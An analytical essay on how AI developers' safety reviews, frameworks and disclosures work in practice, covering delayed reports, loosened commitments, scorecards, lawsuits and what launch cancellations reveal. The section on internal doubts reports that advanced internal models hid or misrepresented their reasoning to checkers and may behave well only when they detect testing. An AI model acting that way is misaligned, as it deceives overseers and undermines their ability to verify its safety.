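Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google justified the delay by saying the March version was experimental, but that distinction is hard to defend when the public can use the model. Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework and published one in August, after it had released Grok 4 without a safety report. An adviser said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release, so its testing may have been better than its published documentation suggested.

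Developers have also loosened their rules. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for those protections so that the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic recorded the change publicly and did add protections, but because it made the change before the release, the original standard never applied to a model.

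In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to unilaterally stop training models if its safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment.

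Kaplan's argument has some merit. If one careful developer stops and three careless ones carry on, the world may be no safer and the careful one loses its influence. But testing standards can fall when every developer reasons this way. Suppose developers A and B each require 60 days of testing but will match the shortest period any competitor uses. If developer C, which has no such rule, launches after 10 days, A and B can both go down to 10 days with a clear conscience, although neither thinks that is enough. Each can also cite the other as a further reason.

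Shared limits would solve this if companies kept to them. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose a starting point for shared safety standards. A company that reserves the right to depart from its own rules has a good reason to want common ones, though proposing them is much easier than cancelling a model.

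### Doubts inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and staff who understood the consequences of release feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

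OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it might slow down or withhold models even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson said Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

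The sources are anonymous and the report gives no figure beyond "many", so readers can't tell what share of either company's staff agrees. The report also doesn't show that the reviews have failed. The companies had not released the models their staff were worried about, as would be expected if the reviews worked. Releasing one over the same objections would be stronger evidence against the reviews.

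Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning, or written misleading versions of it for the people checking. A test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves well because it has noticed the test. OpenAI does look for this. The contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on models faking good behaviour and evading monitors, as well as evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation. But a reviewer can follow the procedure perfectly and still record only how the model behaves when it expects to be watched.

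### Who scores the promises

In 2025 Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would score zero on that item, so the scores reflect disclosure at least as much as conduct.

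The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. Independent experts use public evidence and companies' survey answers to give the companies letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai got Ds, and Alibaba got a D−.

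Both exercises found that developers differ a good deal, and the ranking is plausible, but neither could show what a company would have released without its reviews. A developer could raise its score by publishing a better framework and still launch the same models on the same days. Employers once improved their position in court in a similar way, by adopting procedures that judges did not examine.

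### Safety records as evidence

Lawyers have started to use developers' safety records, and both sides of a lawsuit can quote the same ones. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They relied partly on OpenAI's own monitoring, which had flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content. They argued that the company could see the danger and did not step in. They also alleged that it had compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week to launch ahead of Google.

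OpenAI denied responsibility. Its lawyers also used the chat logs, arguing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and they defended GPT-4o's pre-release testing. A developer with no monitoring would have avoided the problem but also lacked the defence.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack also concerns the gap between what OpenAI promised about its testing and what happened. In its August account of its new safeguards, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all uses of its models with tools. Other developers can learn from that admission, but it may not help OpenAI in the lawsuit, because the state's lawyers can use it too. The General Motors engineer who put a price on fuel-fire deaths left his company with a similar problem, although his analysis had pointed towards a fix that the company did not make.

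A company's lawyers might conclude that its next risk report should be vaguer, but California law now requires a report with each new model. A developer whose engineers had never looked for dangerous behaviour would also struggle to explain that to a jury or to its directors.

### What a launch can tell an outsider

Outsiders can see which models a company releases, when, and what it publishes about them, but they usually can't see a draft that recommended waiting, an objection that a manager overruled, or a model that a team fixed before anyone wrote a report. A cancelled launch is therefore much more informative about whether reviews affect releases than one that goes ahead.

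Suppose one new model in ten has a serious flaw. A review that works catches 80 per cent of those and stops their launch, so it cancels 8 per cent of releases. If the review is only a formality, the developer cancels 1 per cent of releases, all because the model has no commercial prospects. Someone who is initially 50 per cent confident that a developer's review works should be 48 per cent confident after one launch goes ahead, and still 32 per cent confident after ten in a row. A single cancellation should raise their initial confidence from 50 to 89 per cent.

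The last figure depends on how often a company would drop a model anyway. If unreliable models are hard to sell, and a company with a paper review would cancel 4 per cent of launches, one cancellation raises the figure only to 67 per cent. GPT-6.1 Astra looks closer to this case, because its faults would have annoyed customers as well as worried safety staff. The example also leaves out reviews that catch flaws earlier. A developer that finds every flaw during training would never cancel a launch, and from outside it would look the same as one whose reviewers approve everything.

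Outside assessors working inside a company could tell whether its risk reviews change what it releases. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover secure access on site, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes, and when the assessors may publish. This gives the assessors much more access than they would get from reading a system card. The test of the arrangement will be whether they can publish a finding that OpenAI dislikes about a model it wants to sell.

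Even good assessors of releases could miss what matters most if developers keep their strongest models to themselves, a step that staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI have debated. Under California's law, the public can read a report on each released model, but not the summaries about models used only inside the company. A developer that held back a dangerous model would therefore publish less about it than if it had released it, even though thousands of the developer's own agents might be working with it every day.
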